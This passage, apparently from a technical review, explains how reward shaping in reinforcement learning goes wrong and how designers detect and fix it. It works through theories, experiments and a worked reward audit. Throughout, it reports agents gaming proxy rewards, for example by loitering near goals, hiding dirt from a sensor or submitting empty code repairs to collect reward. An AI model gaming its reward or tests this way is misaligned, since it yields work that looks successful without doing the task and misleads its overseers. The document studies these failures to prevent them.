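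Yan and colleagues also tried schedules that reduced the randomness of actions over time regardless of performance. The best of these often matched GAGE on individual tasks, although GAGE did better overall. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from keeping the actions random for longer.

GAGE needs no map or demonstrations, but the designer has to know which reward term measures the goal and how high that term can go, or else estimate a target for the total return. Yan and colleagues tested targets from 0.1 to 10 times the return of the best tuned PPO policy. The lowest targets ended exploration too soon and prevented learning in four tasks, while the highest kept the actions too random.

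The method also does not guide exploration. It could stop an agent from settling permanently in the pocket at P, but the agent would still have to find the way round by chance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that GAGE may be of limited use in long tasks with sparse rewards.

### Sparse in space or sparse in time

If dense rewards create dead ends, a designer might prefer sparse ones. Whether that is practical depends on why sparse rewards are slow to learn from. A reward can be sparse in space, because only a small region earns it, or in time, because it comes only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

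In their model, an agent chooses a velocity for each time step and receives a reward based on where it ends up, minus a small cost for effort. The reward is a bell curve centred on the target. If d is the agent's starting error divided by the width of this curve, the learning time for large d is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d².

The table gives relative learning times, calculated from their full formulas, for an agent that has to reduce its error to a tenth of the curve's width. The second column assumes almost no random variation in where the agent ends up. In the third column, the amount and direction of exploration change with the remaining error.

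| Starting error (in widths) | Little exploration | Adjusted exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 445 | 74 |
| 6 | 3.9 million | 241 |

Adjusted exploration helps enormously at long distances, but the formula for it uses the exact distance and direction to the target. An agent with that information would hardly need to explore. Vastola and Rajan found a similar benefit without this information when the target varied widely between episodes. In that setting, learning temporarily spread out the agent's final positions, which made it hit the target more often.

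Dividing the episode into more time steps did not cause this kind of slowdown. The agent first learned to reach the target, then to take a straighter, more efficient path. This suggests that a designer should first make the reward broader in space, and that giving it at every step matters less. Rudin and colleagues' final-position reward for the four-legged robot fits this. It was broad in space but applied only in the last second, and it worked better on obstacle courses than a position reward given at every step.

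But the model has no walls, so in it a broader reward always helps the agent find the target. On the map with the pocket, a broader reward would draw the agent towards P. Both distance rewards in the first table lead to this dead end, although one applies at every step and the other only at the end of the episode.

The analysis also models the average effect of many training episodes and ignores random variation between updates. It may therefore understate how much a late reward hinders learning, because in practice the algorithm must use a limited number of noisy attempts to identify which actions earned the reward. Rudin and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty.

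## General theories of why a proxy reward comes apart from the task

Different reward calculations explain loops, loitering, overshoot and dead ends. Researchers have also proposed general theories of how a policy can earn more proxy reward while doing worse at the task. These theories compare the *true reward*, which would express exactly what the designer wants, with the proxy that the agent trains on, which includes any shaping.

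### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers usually attach shaping rewards to states that are useful because of what can happen next. A gripper 4 cm from its target has achieved nothing yet, but it is well placed. Such a state has a low reward and a high *value*, meaning the reward that a good policy can expect from there on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that mix the two. In their definition, a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling and an added constant, it equals

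(1 − β)r + βV*,

where r is the true reward, V* is the value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

One example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. The middle state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move to the goal. The goal has a reward of M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

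With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of M/20, or 5, to encourage the agent towards the goal. Under this proxy, cycling earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5. The best policy for the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, a β of about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation has the same effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

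They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit. Loitering meets both because an agent can collect the bonus at a terminal goal only once but can collect the reward for hovering on every step.

The first condition depends partly on how the algorithm counts reward. A simulator usually starts a new attempt as soon as the arm reaches the goal, but the algorithm counts no reward after a terminal state. If it counted rewards across attempts, an arm that earned a bonus of 5 by finishing every five steps would average 1 per step, more than the 0.62 per step for hovering at 4 cm.

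Using the optimal value function V* directly as the reward can work very badly, even though V* may be the ideal shaping potential, because it encourages the agent to stay in the highest-value state it can remain in.

People can make the same mistake when they judge behaviour instead of writing a formula. Some algorithms learn a reward from people's choices between short clips, on the assumption that people compare only what happens within each clip. If people also consider where each clip leads, the learned reward includes expected future reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the optimal value function V* plus a constant. They think this happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder and stayed at the top instead of finishing the level, which would have ended the game.

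The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. A typical distance bonus is not an exact mixture of r and V*. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too narrow for real tasks, but the two conditions are still useful as a warning sign.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

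J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two rewards disagree about which policy is better.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy sometimes ranks one outcome above another that the owner values equally, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

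This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Their main theorem shows that this problem is general. It assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If those frequencies can vary slightly in every possible direction, then outside these two cases some change will raise one return and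 lower the other.

Potential-based shaping is consistent with the theorem because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A shaping reward that changes the ranking must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies, unless it ranks all policies equally.

Ng, Harada and Russell's converse concerns the best policy in at least one environment. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies within each environment, but the two policies ranked in the wrong order need not include the best one. In the earlier example of waiting near a goal worth 100, the best policy under the proxy reaches the goal. But waiting forever earns a proxy reward of 90, while a clumsy policy that goes straight in and crashes half the time earns 50, although only the clumsy policy ever reaches the goal. The proxy and the task reward are therefore a hackable pair, even though fully optimising the proxy leads to the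 right behaviour.

The theorem still applies to sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, since these also contain open sets, but it does not apply to finite sets. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks some policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.

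Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition also counts policies that do the task well but earn little proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports treating wrongly low rewards differently from wrongly high ones. In its analysis of policy-gradient training, wrongly low rewards are usually harmless if they are below the average reward at the start of training, unless they apply to the best possible output. This exception matters for shaping because a distance reward can undervalue the only route around a wall.

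*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In the waiting example, suppose the reference policy is a controller that succeeds half the time, and the proxy meets the correlation requirement. The proxy is then hackable with a finishing bonus of 10, because the best policy for it waits forever, but not with a bonus of 100.

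### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is often summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why this can happen gradually during training.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted frequencies of taking each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function defines a direction in this space, and the farther a policy's point lies in that direction, the higher its return.

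Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward also rises. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it. Moving along the face still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, after which the true reward may again start to fall.

In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the directions of the true reward and the proxy that assigns 5 to the middle state differ by only about 3°, measured in the space of time spent in each state. The table follows the steepest path from a policy that chooses at random between moving and staying.

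| Point on the path | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Always moves on from the middle state | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Always moves on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the middle state | 5 | −1 |

Training passes through the best possible policy and then abandons it.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance along the path falls below

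sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's arrow.

Below this level, the path is so close to a right angle with the proxy that some reward within θ of the proxy would fall. In the example, a limit of 4° stops training at the best policy, an overcautious limit of 40° stops it at 0.82, and a mistaken limit of 1° lets it continue to −1. For potential-based shaping the angle is zero, so training need not stop early.

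They tested the theory in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using random pairs of rewards and mixtures of the two as proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% is not an estimate of how often shaping fails in practice, because the rewards were random rather than designed for a task.

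The theory also cannot explain local optima, such as a gripper stuck behind a wall, because a path that keeps increasing the proxy reward on such a solid always ends at the best policy for the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues expect real training algorithms to follow the steepest path only roughly.

Optimising a proxy does not always make the true score rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simpler form of optimisation, in which a program generates several answers and favours those with high proxy scores. In some cases the true score fell from the start, and in others it fell and then recovered with more samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case in which optimising the proxy does no harm because the proxy is the true score plus a constant. This holds for finished answers, but not when the constant is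 added at every step of a task that the agent can shorten or prolong.

### Do more capable agents exploit shaping more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, and they call these sudden drops *phase transitions*.

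In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This stranded its passengers but raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars on the highway kept moving quickly.

More training, finer control and better information also reduced the true reward, although Pan and colleagues tested each in only one environment. Most of the proxies that failed were positively correlated with the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded survival without shooting. Larger networks usually did better on both because they flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints.

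In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe ones. Their crudest reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusing. A separate model judged 42.6% of the smallest model's answers to be reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's. But the largest model's answers were still worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons.

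*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests of whether the features worked together. Almost all agents did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores. Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. But a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the whole program, so the gap measures more than exploitation.

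Other results on the effect of model size are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation of a weak automated grader increased by about 25 percentage points during training at all three model sizes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking only above a certain model size in its coding environment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons.

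In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could earn reward by solving problems or by hacking. On an easier set of problems, one model kept solving them honestly, while another that solved fewer returned to hacking. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions counted in each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. A more capable model may therefore hack less because it can earn enough reward honestly.

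These results are easier to reconcile if one asks which behaviour earns more reward and which is easier to learn.

| | Exploit is easier to learn | Task is easier to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit earns more | Agents exploit the reward at most levels of ability | Agents do the task until they are able to find the exploit |
| Task earns more | Agents exploit the reward until they are able to do the task | Agents do the task |

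Pan and colleagues' merging car belongs in the top right cell, as do the intricate loopholes that Krakovna and colleagues expect better algorithms to find. The robot dog that balanced instead of walking belongs in the bottom left, because longer exploration got it moving. The simulated humanoid that lunged at its target belongs in the top left, because deeper networks did not stop it from lunging.

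The accounts also make different predictions about the gripper that gets more reward for hovering than for finishing. Under Marklund and colleagues' conditions, it should end up just outside the goal. Hackability implies only that the reward and the task rank some pair of policies differently. The geometric account allows the gripper's success rate to rise as it learns to approach, then fall as it learns to hover. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that finer control could make the fall worse, because a clumsy arm would sometimes reach the goal by accident. None of the recent tests above involved a shaped robot task, so this last prediction remains untested on such tasks.

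### What catalogues of failures can show

Much of the evidence for specification gaming comes from collections of examples. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved.

Two of their cases involve rewards for intermediate progress. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, winning was too rare to learn from, so agents commonly trained on the game score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of progressing. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again. The reward counted each loss of shield but did not subtract the recovery, the same fault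 as in the bicycle's reward.

Catalogues like these can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it works. Similar cases from different algorithms suggest that the fault lies in the reward rather than in one training method. First-hand accounts help correct errors introduced in retelling.

Catalogues of reward exploits cannot show how often shaping fails, because they don't record how many shaped rewards people tried. They also favour surprising cases. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They note that researchers usually fix such bugs and move on without publishing them, so many failures never reach a catalogue. Catalogues also leave out most shaping rewards that work, and robots that simply stand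 still.

Estimating a failure rate requires a sample chosen before anyone knows the results. Booth and colleagues' test of 30 experts came closest to this, but its figure of 53% applies to one small grid world. Pan and colleagues' five failures out of nine are even weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because they built all nine proxies to be flawed.

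## How people and language models write shaping rewards, and how flaws are found

Most people design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. This method is weak because the designer sees only what one algorithm learned, which may not be the behaviour that earns the most reward.

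### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied a grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions at discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and for each discount factor ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The three rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One function kept agents fed for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but for only about 12,600 at γ = 0.99.

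Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Of six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C ranked the 107 expert-written reward functions with a correlation above 0.2. They were also the only pair to agree on the best function, which was the true aim itself, giving 1 for every step the agent was fed and 0 otherwise.

The 30 experts in the study each had an hour and tried about four reward functions on average. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn this task without it. The 53% failure rate applies when the food and water are in opposite corners. When they are in neighbouring corners, only 17% of the final functions had the wrong optimal policy.

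One expert gave a reward of 1 per step for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. If the food is nine steps from the water, an agent that goes to eat earns 1 per step for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, then walks back for nine steps at −1 each. Even if it never gets thirsty on the way out, the whole trip averages only about 0.1 per step, compared with up to 0.3 for staying at the water and drinking.

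Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had rejected a function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers count this as overfitting to the expert's own set-up, but they did not rerun the experts' own settings in this test, so some experts may simply have picked the worse function.

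They advise keeping two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed, so researchers can use it to compare algorithms. The other is for training and can be tuned like any other setting.

### Comparing a reward with human judgement

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and judged that at least 13 used shaping. The shaping rewarded cars for behaviours such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

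"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks, most of which don't require a trained agent. The first is whether any shaping is known to be safe, or at least has a persuasive argument that it is. The second takes two drives, one of which people agree is better, and checks that the reward ranks them the same way. Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre and −5 for a crash. A car that drives 10 km and then crashes scores 5, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Most people would prefer the parked car, so this reward fails.

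The third check is for risk. The designer calculates how likely a crash must be before the reward favours staying parked. If completing a trip earns 10 and a crash loses 100, the break-even probability is 10/110, or about 9%. The reward therefore favours driving even when almost one trip in eleven ends in a crash, although the penalty is ten times the reward for a completed trip.

Most of the published reward functions failed these first three checks, and on some tests every one failed. The other checks are for loopholes that trained agents have found, outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. If a description omits the discount factor, for example, it is impossible to tell whether waiting gives a higher return than finishing.

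Deciding what counts as shaping was partly subjective, because driving has no agreed true reward. The ranking test also finds a flaw only if someone thinks to compare a pair of drives that exposes it.

### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now write reward code. Two early systems were Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2024. Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots and ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates. Text2Reward turned a task description and a compact summary of the environment into a dense reward.

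Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, argue that these systems gave little insight into why a reward fails, and treat reward design as debugging. In their main experiments, the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function and PPO trains an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds too rarely, the language model receives its own code, the results and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version. After up to three of these rounds, a fresh agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

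They found two common failures. In *reward flooding*, small rewards on many steps outweigh the reward for success. One function for DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, these rewards can add up to 2, while MiniGrid tasks like this one give at most 1 for reaching the goal. In the other failure, the language model's function misrepresented the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the shaping seemed too weak to help.

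The main warning appears when the average shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. A second warning, for weak shaping, appears when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. The table gives final success rates on five of the nine grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the language model | With revisions | Written by people |
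|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a great deal on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. Extra training does not explain these gains, because agents without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor when they trained for the same total number of episodes. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping.

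### How much the warnings contributed

The revision prompts contained the warnings about the latest run and a general list of common reward mistakes. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues removed first the warnings and then the list.

| Information given for revisions | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
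| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The list alone accounts for much of the improvement, and the remaining difference between the first two rows could be chance.

A stricter test gave the language model the list and a full description of the environment from the start, then compared its first attempt with its revised version. Across three models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest was for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where the success rate rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, but six of the ten runs did not change.

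Trying several reward functions may work as well as revising one in response to warnings. When Wang and colleagues trained five functions with five random seeds each on DoorKey-8×8, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). A bad function therefore tended to fail with every seed, which makes it easy to spot in a short trial. A method that generated two functions, revised the better one twice and kept the best version scored 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Revision guided by warnings scored 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of episodes and calls to the language model, though these differences could be due to chance.

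The main warning can also flag progress as exploitation. If a reward function gives 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door, an agent that has learned to earn both rewards but has not yet found the goal averages 0.6 with no successes. In a small test with three runs per version, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the experimenters removed this warning. The warning would also miss an agent that collects shaping rewards until the last moment and then completes the task, because its success rate is high.

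On walking and running tasks, the warning was false every time. These tasks have no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000. The language model responded by removing useful reward terms. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on the revised rewards scored 525, while agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882. Basing the warning on whether the return was rising or falling stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

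### Fading the shaping out

A designer can also keep an imperfect shaping reward but limit when it applies. The simplest way is to fade it out during training, so that the agent eventually trains on the task reward alone. This works only if the agent has learned something useful by then. An agent that has only learned to collect shaping reward in a loop may then get no reward to learn from. Rudin and colleagues avoided this with their walking robot by removing the shaping only once the task reward had reached half its maximum.

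Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, combine fading with shaping that applies only to failures. A small vision-language model describes what went wrong in each attempt by a simulated robot arm, and the method converts this description and the arm's visible progress into a shaping score between −1 and 1. The task reward is −1 for an unsuccessful step and 1 for a successful one. Only unsuccessful steps receive shaping, with the weight

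ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P).

P is the larger of the recent success rate and the square of the share of steps that made progress. As P rises towards 1, the weight falls to ρ_min, which is small but not zero.

The score is based on a potential, but the formula passes each change through a tanh curve, which compresses large changes more than small ones. Three gains of 1 count as 2.3 in total, while a single loss of 3 counts as only 1.0. An arm that approached in small steps and fell back in one large step would therefore earn a net positive shaping reward. It still couldn't increase its total reward by repeating this, because the task reward and a ρ that is always below 1 keep the reward for every unsuccessful step below zero, even with the highest shaping score.

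On ten tasks with varying goal positions, the method averaged a 70.4% success rate, compared with 64.6% for the best rival and 49.8% for the task reward alone. On a smaller set of tasks, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the full method with versions missing a component, such as the adaptive weight. They report that the full method did 19% better than the best of these versions.

### Adding penalties later

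Penalties for rough or wasteful movement can stop a robot from learning a task, because standing still avoids them. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore train in two stages. The first uses only the task reward, including any shaping. Once that reward stops improving, the second stage gradually introduces terms for things like smoothness and effort. The full reward is

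(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

and w rises from zero to its final value over 200,000 steps. The software stores both rewards for every step, so it can recalculate the total for old experience as w changes.

With a final w of 0.25, success averaged 97.6% across four simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 62.1% for training on the full reward from the start. The exact time of the switch mattered little, as long as the first stage was long enough for the policy to learn the task.

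At w = 0.75, both methods had success rates near zero. At that weight, the full reward may have been highest for a policy that doesn't complete the task. For example, if completing the task earns a task reward of 1 and a behaviour reward of 0.6, while standing still earns a task reward of 0 and a behaviour reward of 1, then completing the task scores higher only when w is below about 0.71. Above that, learning the task first only delays the robot learning to stand still. The method also doesn't fix flaws in the task's own shaping terms.

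### Paying for steps only if the outcome is good enough

*Gating* makes shaping rewards conditional on the outcome of the episode. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tested it on a language model that repairs software by running commands, editing files and submitting its changes. The outcome reward was 10 for changes that passed the tests, 0 for changes that failed them, −1 for an empty submission and −2 for never submitting. The agent also earned 0.1 for each correctly formatted action, plus a reward for using its tools correctly.

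If these rewards are added together, the agent has a reason to loiter, because submitting ends the episode and each further well-formed action earns at least 0.1. Twenty such actions are enough to offset the difference in reward between a failed repair and never submitting. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on the sum, the share of tasks in which it submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

With gating, the model received rewards for its steps only if the outcome was good enough. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training updates, then fell to 80.6% after 100. But the model solved only 0.2% of the tasks, the same as before training. After 75 updates, it changed the code in only 22.4% of attempts, so about three quarters of its submissions were empty. An empty submission scores −1 instead of −2 and is much easier to produce than a repair.

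The published description and formula disagree about whether a repair that fails its tests can still earn the step rewards. If it can, the model could earn them with any change to the code. If it can't, almost no attempt earned them, and the improvement came from the outcome reward alone.

The main difficulty with gating is that if the model rarely succeeds, the gate removes nearly all the shaping and leaves a sparse reward. At a success rate of 0.2%, a group of eight attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, therefore recommends requiring full success only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The same difficulty affects methods that learn a dense reward by comparing past successes with failures, such as the one in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker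 and Levine, 2026).

A gate also doesn't stop an agent from padding a successful attempt with extra well-formed actions before it submits. A cap on the total step reward would limit this.

### Constraints on known exploits

A designer who knows how an agent might exploit a reward can limit that behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a cleaning robot in a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that look clean to a sensor, so picking up a patch and covering it each add 1. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy covered two patches and delivered none.

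Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each patch covered, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip, so

increase in the proxy = deliveries + cost.

If the software could keep the cost at or below K, the number of deliveries would be at least the increase in the proxy minus K. With K = 0, the robot would have to deliver every patch it cleared, although it could also satisfy the limit by doing nothing. Software can enforce part of this limit by disabling the rug. It is harder to ensure that the robot never ends an episode holding dirt, because the software would have to block any pickup that comes too late for a delivery.

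The experiment used a penalty of twice the cost instead of a strict limit, so covering a patch earned 1 − 2 = −1. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. But half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and this agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

The paper describes the new policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its figures show a cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been carrying a third patch at the end. Discounting could explain this, because picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only on the last step. At γ = 0.95, the discounted penalty is less than 1 if the robot picks the dirt up at least 14 steps before the end. The robot's inputs also don't include the time, so it can't detect when the penalty is close.

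### A worked audit

A designer can find many of these flaws before training by writing down a few bad behaviours and calculating what each would earn. Suppose a wheeled robot starts 2 m from its charger and should touch it gently. It moves at most 10 cm per step and has 200 steps, and γ is 0.99. The first draft of the reward has four terms:

- 1 per metre closer to the charger, with nothing deducted for moving away
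- 0.1 for each step that ends within 30 cm of the charger
- 5 for touching the charger, which ends the episode
- −1 for hitting a wall, which also ends the episode

A robot that brakes and touches the charger on step 25 earns about 2.55 along the way and 5 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 3.93 for contact, or 6.5 in total. A robot that stops 20 cm away earns 1.65 for the approach and 7.17 for its 184 steps within 30 cm of the charger, or 8.8 in total. The table gives the returns for these two behaviours and four others under three versions of the reward.

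| Behaviour | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish: touch the charger gently on step 25 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Wait 20 cm away until time runs out | 8.8 | −8.5 | 0 |
| Circle: move between 30 cm and 10 cm away at half speed | 10.6 | −6.8 | 0 |
| Crash: hit a wall on step 5 without getting closer | −1.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Barely succeed: hit the charger at full speed on step 20 | 6.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
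| Stand still at the start | 0 | −17.3 | 0 |

Under the first draft of the reward, the robot gets more reward by waiting or circling than by finishing. Circling earns about 0.125 per step, so the second draft subtracts 0.2 per step, which makes circling a net loss. But the robot now gets more reward by hitting the charger at full speed than by arriving gently, because the faster approach avoids five steps of penalties.

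Crashing into a wall still scores less than finishing, but much more than standing still. Suppose the robot drives to the charger and, if it can't touch the charger, waits nearby until time runs out. On average, this scores more than crashing only if the robot touches the charger in more than about 62% of attempts. A robot that is still learning might therefore settle on crashing.

The third draft replaces the step penalty, the reward for being nearby and the one-sided progress reward with potential-based shaping. The potential Φ is 2 minus the distance to the charger in metres, with a minimum of zero, and it is set to zero when the episode ends. The time limit is a real end to the task, so the robot's inputs include the time left. Because Φ is zero at the start and the end, the shaping adds nothing to the total for any behaviour. The robot now earns 5 only if it touches the charger at 0.1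 m/s or less, and a faster impact counts as a crash. Of the six behaviours, finishing gently now earns the most, and crashing earns less than standing still.

The audit covers only the behaviours on the list. In a small grid, a program can calculate the optimal policy for a reward directly, as Booth and colleagues did for the experts' functions. For larger tasks, the designer can add new exploits to the list as trained agents find them.

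The third draft also fails Knox and colleagues' risk check. The robot earns 5 for docking and loses 1 for a hard impact, so when it is right beside the charger, trying to dock beats waiting whenever its chance of success is above 1/6. Docking is therefore worth trying under this reward even if four attempts in five damage the charger. If the owner would accept a hard impact in at most 5% of attempts, the penalty has to be 95. But with a penalty that large, a robot that is still learning earns more by staying away from the charger. The designer could start with a penalty of 1 and raise it once the robot docks reliably, much as Freitag and colleagues add their behaviour terms after the robot has learned the task.
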